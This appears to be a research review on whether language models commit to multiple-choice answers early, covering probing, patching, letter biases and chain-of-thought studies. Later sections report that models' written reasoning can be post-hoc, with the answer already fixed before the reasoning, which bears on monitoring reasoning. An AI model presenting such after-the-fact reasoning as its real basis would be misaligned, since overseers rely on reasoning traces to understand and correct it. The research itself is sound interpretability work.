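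Feng and Steinhardt called this direct binding and found it in an older model with two options. It is consistent with the relabelling test, which found the winner's position but not its letter at the end of the options, because each boundary can hold its own option's letter before any single state holds the winner's. It also makes the last step simpler than a search for the letter token. An attention head at the last token can find the boundary with the strongest mark and copy the letter stored there, which is close to how Sun and colleagues describe their decision heads.

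Llama's score of 0.178 is still unexplained. In this row the content has moved and the options are matched by letter, so the clean state goes back to the same line, with the same letter in front of it. It carries the right mark, letter and position, and every hypothesis considered so far predicts a high score. Qwen scores 0.910 in this row, its best result in the table.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the whole state clashes with its new surroundings because it encodes "white" at the end of a line that reads "brown", whereas a change along one direction leaves most of the local information intact. But the same clash occurs when the letter has moved and the options are matched by letter, since that patch also puts a state on the wrong line, and there Llama scores 0.937. A few questions with nearly equal clean and corrupted logits may also have distorted the average. Counting how often the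 model writes C would show whether the 0.178 reflects the model's behavior or the scoring formula.

### The winner signal at the end of the options

Wong and colleagues patched the four-way probe's row space at the end of the options and at the tokens of the answer prefix. Faithfulness was negligible at the end of the options and at "Answer", rose at the colon, then jumped above 1 at the final "(".

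They conclude that the early winner signal doesn't determine the letter by itself. They think the answer prefix prompts the model to convert its information about the options into a form that directly controls the next token. Their discussion still describes the model as committing to a winner early, but the patching doesn't support this, because a commitment has to affect the answer.

However, the prompts with the letter moved could not have shown an effect before the last token. White is third in both runs, so a patch that carries the winner's position changes nothing. At the last token, the signal reflects the letter, which differs between the two prompts, so the score can rise. If the model used the position all along, these prompts would still produce a jump from no effect to a large one at "(".

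Only the prompts with the content moved can test the early winner signal. White is third in the clean prompt and first in the corrupted one. If the model used the position stored at the end of the options, the patch would make it choose the third option, which is brown in the corrupted prompt and has the letter C, and faithfulness would approach 1. Wong and colleagues describe the same negligible effect for both kinds of prompt, so the result for the moved-content prompts counts against the signal.

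Wong and colleagues suggest that the score above 1 at the last token comes from an especially strong component. Given Tanyel and Ayvaz's result, it could equally mean that the rest of the state at that token would have pulled the answer back.

### What a null result can mean

The simplest explanation is that the models don't use the winner signal at the end of the options. There is a close parallel in work on rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet. In the largest model of each of the three families they tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the state at the newline, before the model wrote any of the second line.

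Ma and Rui then replaced the newline's state, in every layer at once, with the state from a prompt with a different rhyme. In thirteen of the fourteen models, at most 7 per cent of the new second lines switched to that rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, 67 per cent did. Replacing the state at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme much more often in most models, about 75 per cent of the time in the largest Qwen and Llama. These models went back to the rhyming word when they needed it. Ma and Rui suggest that the readable signal at the newline may come from attention collecting information that nothing later uses. Their patching results rest on only five pairs of prompts with twenty completions each, but the difference between 7 and 67 per cent is too big for the small sample to matter much.

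In multiple choice, the option boundaries correspond to the rhyming word. Patching the end of the options leaves the earlier boundaries unchanged, so in the prompt with the content moved, the first line still has a "correct" mark and the letter A. If the last token reads the boundaries directly, the model will answer A whatever the patched token holds. Even if the model normally uses both sources, one of them still points to A.

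The probe may also have found a direction that the model doesn't use. A classifier needs only enough directions to separate four classes, and it will use whichever differences are most reliable, including by-products of the signal that affects the answer. Mueller and colleagues allowed sixteen directions for the winner's position at the last token, whereas the probe's row space has about three. If most of the position signal lies outside those three, the patched state still encodes "first" in the other directions. The number of directions can't be the only problem, since changing a single direction was enough to move the answer at the option boundaries. But Wong and colleagues report whole-state scores for the option boundaries and not for the end of the options, so we can't rule out a mismatch between the probe's directions and the ones the model uses.

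Patching at the wrong layer can also hide an effect. If the model hasn't yet written the signal, the next layer can undo the patch by collecting the marks from the boundaries again. A patch comes too late once the last token has copied the signal. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect at around layer 30, just as patching the newline began to work. Patching only at layer 20 would have wrongly suggested that the newline doesn't matter.

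Ma and Rui also show that testing the parts of a real route one at a time can fail to detect it. No single attention head at Gemma's newline had a measurable effect, but replacing the outputs of five heads together changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of completions, about three quarters of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer.

### Experiments that would decide between these explanations

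The most direct test uses two prompts that list the same options in a different order, so that the model picks A in one and C in the other. The test copies the model's whole state at the end of the options, in all layers at once, from the second prompt into the first, so there is no need to choose particular directions or a layer. If the model then answers C, it uses something at the end of the options that the probe missed. If it still answers A, either it doesn't use this state or it can also get the answer another way.

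To test whether the last token gets its information directly from the earlier boundaries or through the end of the options, a researcher can copy in the clean states at all the earlier boundaries while keeping the end of the options corrupted. If C returns in full, the information comes directly from the boundaries. If C returns only partly, some of it must pass through the end of the options. In Gemma, Ma and Rui used a related technique that follows a signal from one token to another through chosen heads. It reproduced 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the newline's whole state.

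The newline at the end of the options is also the boundary of the fourth option, so patching or blocking it affects that option's mark and letter as well as any record of the winner. Adding a neutral line after the list, such as a reminder to choose one answer, would give the model a separate place to store the winner, which the researcher could then patch without affecting any option.

One test blocks the last token from attending to the neutral line or the answer prefix. If the model answers as well as before, it doesn't need a winner stored there. From some middle layer onwards, the opposite test hides all the option tokens from the last token, leaving only the later text visible. If the model still answered well, that would be strong evidence that it had already stored a usable winner. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the block also hides the letters, and the whole-state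 results suggest that the models read these from the boundaries.

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) compared prompts that put a background passage before the question and options with prompts that put it after them. Accuracy was over 14 percentage points higher when the passage came first, across many models and datasets. Putting the passage last naturally blocks the option tokens from drawing on it, although the last token can still see everything. If the last token could evaluate the options from scratch, the order should make little difference. The drop in accuracy suggests that models depend on evaluations they make while reading the options, which fits the patching results at the option boundaries. It doesn't show whether they also combine those evaluations to pick an answer before the last token.

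Freezing attention would show how the correctness mark affects the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz do this by repeating a patch while holding all later attention weights at their unpatched values. If the mark directs the last token's attention towards an option, as in Sun and colleagues' account, patching it with the weights frozen should have much less effect. If the effect persists, the mark must reach the answer as part of the information that attention copies, and the model would compare the options after that copying, in the later layers at the last token.

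## Does the early signal track the model's own choice or the correct option?

Commitment is about the answer the model will give, even if that answer is wrong. A probe for the correct option instead tests whether the model's state contains the right answer. The model's answer and the correct one differ only on questions the model gets wrong, so only those questions can show which of the two the early signal tracks.

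### Which target the probes had

Wong and colleagues describe their labels both as the model's choice and as the correct option. In their introduction, they say the winner probe predicts the symbol the model outputs, but in the section on training, they label each prompt with the correct option. When they define top-1 accuracy, they equate the two, writing "the true correct option (the language model's output)".

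The formal definitions all refer to the correct option, so the labels probably came from the ARC-Easy answer key. Readers can't check this in the preprint's code because the link is a placeholder. The preprint doesn't give either model's accuracy on ARC-Easy. The only filter it mentions is the number of options, so the questions presumably include some that the models got wrong.

If their accuracy lies between the 79 and 93 per cent that Mueller and colleagues measured for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each model got between 16 and 49 of the roughly 235 test questions wrong. That is enough to matter, and an overall accuracy figure hides it. Let a be the share of questions the model gets right and p the share on which the probe finds the correct option. The share on which the probe agrees with the model can then lie anywhere between

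a + p − 1 and 1 − |a − p|

If the model and the probe each score 90 per cent against the answer key, they agree on between 80 and 100 per cent of questions. At 100 per cent agreement, the probe repeats all the model's mistakes, so it tracks the model's choice. At 80 per cent, it finds the correct option on every question the model gets wrong.

Knowing where the labels came from wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose the state holds only the model's own choice and the model is right 90 per cent of the time. A probe trained on the answer key would then do best by learning to read the model's choice, even though 10 per cent of its labels don't match that choice.

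### Two readings of a wrong answer

Suppose the model answers A to the question about which object gives off its own light, where A is the Moon and C is the Sun. It may have judged the Moon to be the best option while reading the list. Or it may have picked the Sun and then written the wrong letter, because it looked up the wrong label or because something in the late layers favours A.

The per-option probe at the boundaries and a probe for the letter at the last token would give different pictures:

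| What happened | Option with the highest score at the boundaries | Letter at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| The model picked the Moon early | the Moon | A |
| The model picked the Sun and lost it while producing the letter | the Sun | A, perhaps after C in earlier layers |
| The model had picked nothing when the options ended | no clear leader | A, only in late layers |

The last-token probe predicts A in all three cases, so distinguishing them depends on the early probe. A high score for the Sun doesn't prove the second case, because the state could contain evidence for the Sun that never influenced the model's choice, in which case the model didn't lose anything.

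There is some reason to expect the first kind of mistake from capable models. Many of the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested scored at or near 100 per cent on colour copying but far lower on MMLU and HellaSwag. Because these models can match an option to its letter, Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute their errors on MMLU and HellaSwag to the difficulty of the questions. This evidence is indirect, because a model that matches options to letters well when the answer is obvious may do it less well when two options are nearly tied.

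### Probes on questions that models get wrong

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo found that a probe for the model's own answer was usually more accurate than a probe for the correct answer, often scoring above 90 per cent. They applied both probes at the last token. They used eleven sets of questions, presented each question with its options in several orders, and chose, from 32 prompt formats, the one that spread the model's answers most evenly over the letters.

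Their figures also let us calculate a range for how often the knowledge probe is right when the model is wrong, which they don't report. Let x be the share of questions where only the probe is right and y the share where only the model is right. The probe's accuracy minus the model's is x − y, and x + y can't exceed the share of questions on which the probe and the model disagree. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, the harder half of the collection that includes ARC-Easy, x − y is 0.2 percentage points and x + y is at most 2.0, so x is at most 1.1. The model gets 15 per cent of these questions wrong, so the probe is right on at most 7 per cent of those. The last column of the table gives the range for four sets of questions.

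| Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Model right (%) | Knowledge probe right (%) | Probe and model agree (%) | Share of the model's errors on which the probe is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 85.0 | 85.2 | 98.0 | 1–7 |
| MMLU, science and maths | 54.7 | 54.9 | 91.1 | 0–10 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7 | 76.3 | 62.1 | 45–66 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9 | 89.1 | 59.2 | 73–87 |

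On the science questions, a probe trained to find the correct answer almost always repeats the model's mistakes. Qwen 2.5 7B shows the same pattern, with at most 8 per cent on ARC-Challenge. If ARC-Easy behaves like ARC-Challenge, the early signal that Wong and colleagues found probably also follows the model's own choice, whatever labels they used. This would support early commitment, but it extrapolates from the last token to the end of the options. Park and colleagues also chose only among layers where the prediction probe was at least 85 per cent accurate on validation questions. The model's answer is already easy to read in those layers, which makes agreement more likely.

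On TruthfulQA and BBQ, by contrast, the knowledge probe is right on about half or more of the questions the model gets wrong. On TruthfulQA, the correct answer also becomes readable in earlier layers of Llama than the model's own answer does. Someone who trained a probe only on the correct answers would conclude that the model had chosen its answer at a layer where its actual choice was not yet clear.

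Results on BBQ give reason to doubt that the models knew the answer and failed to give it. In about half of BBQ's questions, the right answer is that the matter can't be determined. Llama picks that option only 13 to 27 per cent of the time, while the knowledge probes pick it 38 to 51 per cent of the time. The probes learned how common that answer is from thousands of training examples, and Llama had no such training, so some of the probes' advantage may come from learning patterns in the test. Park and colleagues found that probes trained on one set of questions mostly transferred poorly to others, which fits this explanation. However, probes did transfer between some sets that call on similar skills, such as TruthfulQA and BBQ-Age.

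They also tried to make the models act on what the knowledge probe reads. If h is the state at the last token, and W_k and W_p hold the weights of the knowledge and prediction probes, their method (leaving out constant terms) changes the state to

h′ = h + W_p (W_pᵀ W_p)⁻¹ (W_kᵀ h − W_pᵀ h)

The edit is the smallest change that makes the prediction probe's scores equal to the knowledge probe's, though in practice it also multiplies the knowledge scores by 10 or 30. Editing six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7 to 73.5 per cent, so the prediction directions influence the answer. But the edit writes a trained classifier's output into the model, and any accurate classifier would raise the score. The gain doesn't show that the model had chosen the right option and then lost it.

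The two probes also read different directions. The average angle between their subspaces was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and approached 90 in later layers, compared with about 89 for random subspaces. This gives some support to the idea that patching the winner signal at the end of the options had little effect because the probe read the wrong directions. That explanation would be less convincing for ARC-Easy, because in Llama the angle was smaller on benchmarks where the model and the knowledge probe agreed more.

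*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme separation in a different task, where the model has to return the value of one of several competing variables in a prompt. When the model returned the wrong value, a linear probe on the final layer still found the right one 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing among some 50 candidates. This makes the second reading of a wrong answer credible in principle. However, the right value in this task appears in the prompt, as in colour copying, whereas a science question requires knowledge that the model may lack.

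### GPT-2's pull towards "A"

The second reading holds only if something late in the network can override the options' content. *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024) found such a mechanism in the GPT-2 family, four models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The paper used five sets of questions with two to five options and tested only questions whose correct answer wasn't A. GPT2-Large answered A on 97.6 to 100 per cent of these questions, depending on the set. GPT2-Small did so on 32 to 63 per cent, and GPT2-XL on 17 to 98 per cent.

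To find the source, Li and Gao applied the logit lens to each MLP's output at the last token and subtracted the correct letter's logit from A's. The largest differences came from late layers, such as layer 9 of 12 in GPT2-Small and layer 34 of 36 in GPT2-Large, counting from zero. The last one or two layers favoured the correct letter, but too weakly to cancel the bias toward A from earlier layers.

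An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

MLP output = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + … + kₙvₙ

The weights k depend on the prompt, but the vectors v are fixed after training. Li and Gao picked the ten largest terms in each suspect layer and kept those that raised A's logit over the correct letter's by more than 4. One vector in layer 34 of GPT2-Large passed this test on all five question sets. When converted into word scores, it favours "A", "An" and similar tokens, which suggests a preference for the letter rather than for the first place in the list. The bias toward A persisted when they filled the options with random characters or random words, especially in the two largest models, so it doesn't depend on comparing the options.

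They then edited the vector directly:

v(new) = v − W[A] + 8 W[correct letter]

Here W[A] is the direction in the model's output matrix that raises the logit of A. After the edit, GPT2-Large answered 96.7 to 100 per cent of the held-out questions correctly. GPT2-Medium did much worse on a five-option set, with 27.5 per cent correct, but reached 98.1 per cent on a two-option set. Swapping certain heads' attention to A with their attention to the correct letter helped much on only one task in one model, so the MLPs seem to matter more.

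The accuracy figures are hard to trust because it is unclear which letter the edit adds. Li and Gao write it as "B/C/D/E", their notation for the correct answer. If the edit adds the correct letter for each question, it gives the model the answer. If it adds the same letters every time, it can weaken A but can't distinguish B from C, and a near-perfect score on five-option common-sense questions would then be very surprising for models this small. With the weights unedited and one or two worked examples in the prompt, average accuracy was between 23 and 47 per cent.

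The experiment shows that a few late vectors can decide the letter almost regardless of the options. It doesn't show that GPT-2 had picked the right option beforehand, because Li and Gao didn't probe the earlier tokens. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has no instruction tuning. Newer models have milder biases, and Wong and colleagues say they didn't examine how such biases affect their two models.

### When the letter and the written answer disagree

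So far, the model's choice has meant the letter it writes first. Some studies treat the most probable first-token letter as the model's answer, but the model can give a different answer when it writes a full sentence. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the two in cases where they disagree. The written answers changed less when the researchers altered the question, and the difference grew as disagreement became more common. Where the two disagreed more than half the time, reordering the options also changed the written answers less than it changed first-token answers that had been corrected for letter preferences with a method called PriDe.

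If a model had fixed its choice before it began to answer, we would expect the letter and the sentence to agree. Frequent disagreement therefore counts against a single early commitment, at least in those models. But the disagreement could also come from the prompt. When a prompt ends with "Answer:", the model may begin with "The", and comparing A, B, C and D then ranks letters that the model wasn't about to write. Wong and colleagues largely avoid this problem by ending their prompts with an open bracket, which makes a letter the natural next token.

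A model also does more computation when it writes more. Park and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 7B got 47.8 per cent of a set of school maths problems right as multiple choice and 91.6 per cent when it could write freely. On TruthfulQA it did better with multiple choice, scoring 58.8 per cent against 41.7 per cent in free text. Neither gap is much evidence of when the model chose, because the written answer may come from a new calculation.

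Changing the prompt only after the options gives cleaner evidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that measured accuracy changed by up to 11 per cent depending on whether the space after "Answer:" was its own token or part of the letter's token. If the prompt has no worked examples, the two versions are identical up to the end of the options, and so are the model's states there, since a token can't draw on later text. Any difference in the answer must therefore arise after that point. When the answer does change, the early state either held no firm choice or held one that the last steps failed to carry through to the letter. An early probe would make the same prediction for both versions, so it could match at most one of the two answers.

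### What else a correctness probe could read

The repeated word in colour copying matters more when the model answers wrongly. If the model writes the wrong letter but the boundary probe still scores "white" highest, the model seems to have chosen correctly and then lost that choice. But a probe that detects repeated words would also score "white" highest, whatever the model had chosen. Colour prompts are therefore a poor test of the second reading, even though errors on them must come from the format.

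ARC-Easy reduces the problem without removing it, since the right answer to a question about light may still share more vocabulary with the question than the wrong ones do. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) contains a check that would work here. The task was to predict, from the first step of a model's written reasoning, whether the final answer would be wrong. Alongside the probe on the model's internal state, the study trained a simple classifier that saw only the words of that step. The difference

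Δ = AUC of the state probe − AUC of the text classifier

measures what the state adds to the words. The state probe reached an AUC of 0.787. For multiple choice, the text classifier would see the question and one option, and a score close to the boundary probe's would mean that the probe may be reading vocabulary.

Wong and colleagues report no control with random labels, but this matters less than it may seem. If every question gets a random label, no probe can predict the labels of unseen questions, so test accuracy should fall to 25 per cent. The control would catch a leak between the training and test questions, which their split by question already guards against. Their weak results in early layers are also some reassurance, because a probe that worked out the answers from the words alone might be expected to succeed there too.

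A probe could also pick up how hard a question is for the model. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on states taken after the question and before the model produced anything. The probes predicted whether the answer would be right in three model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and a direction learned from trivia questions also worked on other knowledge tests. Difficulty is the same for all four options, so it can't explain why the per-option probe scores one above another. But it complicates any study of mistakes, because the questions a model gets wrong are mostly the hard ones, and a probe may do worse on them simply because every signal there is weaker.

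### A test on the model's mistakes

The existing experiments need only a small extension. A researcher would save the model's own letter for every question, then train two probes on the same states at the end of the options, one for the correct option and one for the option the model picked. Half of the questions should be ones the model got wrong, so that the two sets of labels differ half the time. In ordinary data the labels are nearly identical, and the probes would learn almost the same thing.

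The wrong answers should also be spread evenly across the four letters and list positions. If most errors were A, a probe could predict most of them by always choosing the first option. Randomly relabelling the options would separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. Including questions the model narrowly got right would help control for difficulty.

Each probe's predictions on the questions the model got wrong then need scoring against both the model's choice and the correct option. A probe that follows the model's choice perfectly would match it every time and never match the correct option. The baseline for matching the correct option should be 33 per cent rather than the usual 25, because a probe that detects the model's choice and picks at random from the other three options would be right 33 per cent of the time.

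It is feasible to collect enough mistakes to analyse. A model that is right on 90 per cent of ARC-Easy makes about 24 mistakes on the 235 test questions, so a percentage estimated from them is uncertain by about 20 points either way. Rotating the test set through all 2,365 questions would give about 237 mistakes and reduce the uncertainty to about 6 points. MMLU's harder questions would give thousands of mistakes.

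If the early state predicts the model's wrong answers well, the model had settled on them by the end of the options, and the wrong letter reflects a wrong choice. If it predicts the correct option instead, we could call this signal a choice that did not reach the model's answer only if patching showed that the model uses it. The result may well differ between kinds of question, as it did at the last token, where science questions and common misconceptions gave opposite results.

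## Does the account hold for other prompts, tasks and models?

Almost all the experiments so far put the question first, then four options, then a request for the letter. The patching results at the option boundaries suggest that models judge each option as they read it, which they can only do if they have already read the question. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, the LessWrong post that raised the rock-paper-scissors problem, tests what happens when the question comes last.

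### Options before the question

When the options come before the question, the model's state at the newline after an option can't depend on the question. The model may store a score there, but that score can't measure how well the option answers the question. If the model still answers well, it must choose its answer some other way.

The post tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions: ARC-Easy, sums of one-digit numbers, matching definitions to words, and a trivial task that names a word and asks which option it is. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct got 98.6 per cent of ARC-Easy right with the question first and 91.8 per cent with the options first. The author examined the internals of three combinations of model and task that reached 90 per cent in both layouts: Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on ARC-Easy, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on the definitions, and the base Llama 3.2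 3B on the trivial task.

For each combination, the author ranked the attention heads by their direct effect on the correct letter, much as Lieberum and colleagues did in Chinchilla, and kept the top heads that together account for 80 per cent of it. The leading heads were the same for both layouts, in the same order, and very few heads appeared in only one list. The author infers that models use a similar mechanism for both layouts, and that scores at the options can't be the main part of it, since one of the layouts rules them out.

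The accuracy figures show that a model can answer well without such scores, but the loss is larger than the post suggests when it calls the typical difference small. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct makes about six times as many mistakes on ARC-Easy when the options come first (8.2 per cent against 1.4). On another set of questions its accuracy fell from 80.8 to 44.4 per cent, and that of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.6 to 55.2 on one set. In one case, accuracy rose instead, from 41.8 to 74.8 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Apart from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on ARC-Easy, none of these cases met the 90 per cent threshold, so the author would probably have excluded a model that depends heavily on scores at the options before comparing any heads.

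A drop in accuracy when the options come first doesn't prove that models use the scores either. Exams in that format are probably much rarer in training data, and that alone could lower accuracy.

Models can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question, so the claim that a model can't judge an option before reading the question also needs a small correction. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the options from three datasets. The models beat the baseline of always guessing the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 percentage points. Some options evidently look like right answers, perhaps because of how the question writers phrased them or because the models had memorized the test. An options-first prompt could therefore still produce a weak correctness signal at the option boundaries. Neither the post nor Wong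 and colleagues measured how well their models do with the options alone. The same check would be useful for the per-option probe, which might get part of its accuracy from the way right answers tend to look.

### Whether the same heads mean the same method

Direct effect picks out the heads that write the letter and mostly misses those that work through other heads, such as Chinchilla's main content gatherer. A model could pick its option differently depending on whether the question comes first or last, but the two lists of heads would be identical if the same late heads then turned the option into a letter. The author acknowledges this limit, and also says that models may use scores at the options in specific cases to help some other mechanism.

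Even a head that picks the option could appear in both lists while working differently. Researchers at Anthropic describe one way of working in their Transformer Circuits Thread. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, they write, some heads have keys that respond to "correct answer" features and queries that respond to a feature for answering a multiple-choice question. Sun and colleagues' approximation of their decision heads has the same form:

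attention score for option i = a × sᵢ

Here a comes from the last token and sᵢ is the number stored at option i. With the question first, sᵢ can measure how well the option answers it. With the options first, the model fixes sᵢ before it knows what it will have to answer. Take a list that contains a brick, an apple, a feather and a coin, followed by one of these questions:

- Which of these is heaviest?
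- Which of these can you eat?
- Which of these drifts in the wind?

The brick, the apple and the feather must each come first once. But the four stored numbers are the same every time, and a can only keep or reverse their order, so at most two of the options can come first. A model that gets all three right must be matching on more than one number. For example, its last token could carry something like "edible", which the model compares with the information about each option in that option's tokens. Lieberum and colleagues speculated that Chinchilla's content gatherers do this.

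A single head can match both the stored score and the content, because the product of a query and a key is a sum over many directions, and different groups of directions could handle each. The score might decide the result when the question comes first, but the content would have to decide it when the options come first. In both cases the head would attend to the right option and have the same direct effect. So the overlap between the lists is compatible with the post's conclusion, but also with a model that uses stored scores whenever they are available.

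### Questions that need a comparison

The post's other argument doesn't depend on the layout. Where the right answer depends on the other options, as in rock-paper-scissors, the score at the first option can't be final even if the question comes first. A winner signal at the end of the options doesn't have this problem, because by then the model has read everything in the list. But it has no advantage when the question comes last:

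| Prompt | Final score at each option | Winner at the end of the options |
|---|---|---|
| Question first, each option right or wrong by itself | Possible | Possible |
| Question first, options need comparing | Possible only for the last option | Possible |
| Options first | Not possible, except as a guess from the options alone | Not possible, except as a guess |

In an options-first prompt, the model first has everything it needs at the end of the question, whereas in an ordinary prompt this happens at the end of the options. The two-stage account could carry over, with the chosen option's list position readable at the end of the question and its letter only near the final bracket. If the position didn't appear until the answer prefix, this would suggest that models don't choose as soon as they can, and that the early signal in ordinary prompts is a by-product of reading the options after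 the question. The post gives no evidence either way because it covers only heads that affect the output directly.

Scores at the options could also survive the comparison problem in a weaker form. Wong and colleagues mention a "winner-so-far" signal, which a model would have to store after the option in question. Suppose the question asks which material conducts electricity best:

| Option | Best so far? |
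|---|---|
| iron | yes |
| copper | yes |
| silver | yes |
| glass | no |

The winner is the last option with a "yes". Every mark depends only on earlier text, and the model can still find silver at the last token without comparing the materials again. The same method works for rock-paper-scissors with two options, since the second hand either beats the first or doesn't. But the per-option probe looks for a different kind of mark, since three of the four options have this one. The rock-paper-scissors argument therefore rules out a fixed mark of right or wrong at each option, but not marks that compare each option with the ones before it.

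It is less clear how often models need such comparisons in practice. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) found that the gap in accuracy between ARC-Easy and the harder ARC-Challenge shrank by a factor of up to six when models saw all the options together instead of scoring each one separately. So seeing the alternatives helps a lot on the harder questions. But part of the change probably has nothing to do with comparison, because scoring an option by the probability of its wording also lowers the scores of long or unusual options.

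*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2025) suggests that a model may treat several options as correct and pick the least bad one. If this is common, the scores at the boundaries will often be close together, and choosing between them becomes a separate step that the per-option probe doesn't measure. The colour-copying task can't test this because only one colour matches.

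### Prompts that ask for reasoning first

Wong and colleagues warn that models may use different strategies when a prompt asks for an explanation or reasoning before the answer. Hundreds of tokens can then separate the options from the letter. An early choice would have to last through all of them, so such prompts are a harder test of commitment.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for a model's answer before its reasoning begins. They used five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5. Each prompt contains four worked examples and a question with options (A) and (B), and ends with "Let's think step by step:". The tasks are to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from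 some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible.

These questions are multiple-choice only in form, because the two options always mean yes and no. The model can settle the answer before it reaches the options and never has to compare them, so the questions provide little evidence about whether the end of the options is a special position. Cox and colleagues did put yes and no in random order, though, and trained their probes on the meaning of the answer rather than the letter, so a successful probe can't be relying on the letter A or B.

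The probe is the difference between two averages. Cox and colleagues took the state at the colon that ends the prompt for 500 training questions, averaged it over those that the model went on to answer yes, and subtracted the average for those it answered no:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

They then scored 500 new questions by how closely the state at the colon points in the direction of w. They also ran two tests on the written reasoning, each on 50 questions per model and task that the model had answered correctly. One test replaced the reasoning with three dots. The other replaced it with a version edited to imply the opposite answer. The figures below are averages over the five models:

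| Task | Accuracy gained from reasoning (points) | AUC of the probe | Answers changed by dots (%) | Answers changed by wrong reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1 | 0.996 | 7 | 68 |
| Social acceptability | 0 | 0.996 | 1 | 18 |
| Sports | 9 | 0.910 | 24 | 36 |
| Logical deduction | 10 | 0.748 | 6 | 32 |

On the first two tasks, a probe can read the answer almost perfectly before the model writes any reasoning. The probe's AUC is lowest on logical deduction, where reasoning also helps most, and Cox and colleagues conclude that the model works out those answers while it writes. But AUC is only loosely related to the gain from reasoning. Reasoning adds about as much on sports, where the probe does well, as on logical deduction. Within logical deduction, the model that gains most from reasoning, Gemma 2 9B with 24 points, also has the highest AUC at 0.878.

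The test with dots is only weak support for the claim that the model forms its answer before the reasoning, though Cox and colleagues take it as direct support. A model that decides only when it has to write the letter would also keep its answer, as long as it can solve the problem without written reasoning. Logical deduction looks like such a case, because the dots changed only 6 per cent of answers although the probe could barely detect the answer at the colon.

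Editing a model's reasoning helps show whether its choice survives later computation. On anachronisms, where the early signal was nearly perfect, misleading reasoning overturned 68 per cent of correct answers. Cox and colleagues say the model holds its early answer "defeasibly", meaning that contrary text can defeat it. This is much weaker than commitment, but the models didn't write the misleading text, and in their own reasoning they might seldom have argued against their first choice.

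### Steering the answer during the reasoning

To test whether the early direction matters, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the model's state at one layer, for every token after the prompt:

x(new) = x + αw

They increased α step by step and counted how often the answer flipped, then repeated this with random vectors of equal length at right angles to w as a baseline. Steering along w flipped more answers than the baseline for every model and task. The abstract on the conference's website, titled *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, says steering flipped the answer in over 50 per cent of cases. The paper itself claims only that steering "often" flips the answer. That wording is safer, because if a large push left a model guessing between two options, its answer would change about half the time, and the flip rate for the random vectors did level off near 50 per cent.

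Cox and colleagues' procedure leaves the state at the colon unchanged and alters the state at every later token, including those where the model writes its final answer. It may therefore simply make "yes" more likely when the model answers. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have edited an early decision. Wong and colleagues changed the early state itself, as a test of commitment requires, and found hardly any effect at the end of the options.

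Steering seems to work in large part by breaking down the model's reasoning, at least at the stronger settings. Cox and colleagues had another language model classify the steered answers. In a random sample of 200, 108 combined false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow, 47 had only false premises, and 40 had only a faulty conclusion. Cox and colleagues argue against breakdown using an example in which a model that had answered correctly went on to claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and then drew the conclusion that this false claim supports. They say a model whose reasoning had broken down couldn't invent such a suitable premise.

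### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are newer models trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before they answer. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on one of them, GPT-OSS 20B, and mostly failed to reproduce their results. The AUC was well below that of the other models except on anachronisms. Steering did no better than the random baseline, even on anachronisms.

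Results differ for larger reasoning models on easy questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on ordinary four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Its probe learns which tokens in the reasoning so far to use, and predicts the model's final letter. Probes that read a single token did no better than chance, which the paper attributes to the model holding the answer at different tokens at different times.

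The probe was accurate from the start of the reasoning on MMLU-Redux, but on GPQA-Diamond it began near chance and improved gradually. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in one answer started at 90 per cent or higher and never fell below 90 per cent. Boppana and colleagues found that stopping the reasoning once the probe reached 95 per cent confidence saved 68 per cent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97 per cent of the original performance.

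A confident early prediction from a probe can still change. One question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 per cent as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model considered the difference between the two versions, and the answer in the text and the probe's prediction both changed.

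Boppana and colleagues didn't patch or steer anything, so their results concern only what information is present, not whether the model uses it. Their second method, which cuts the reasoning off and asks for an answer at once, measures what the model would say if stopped. As with the dots, the model may choose its answer at that moment. Their probes predict the letter on questions with the usual labels, where each letter always has the same place in the list, so the results can't separate the letter from its position.

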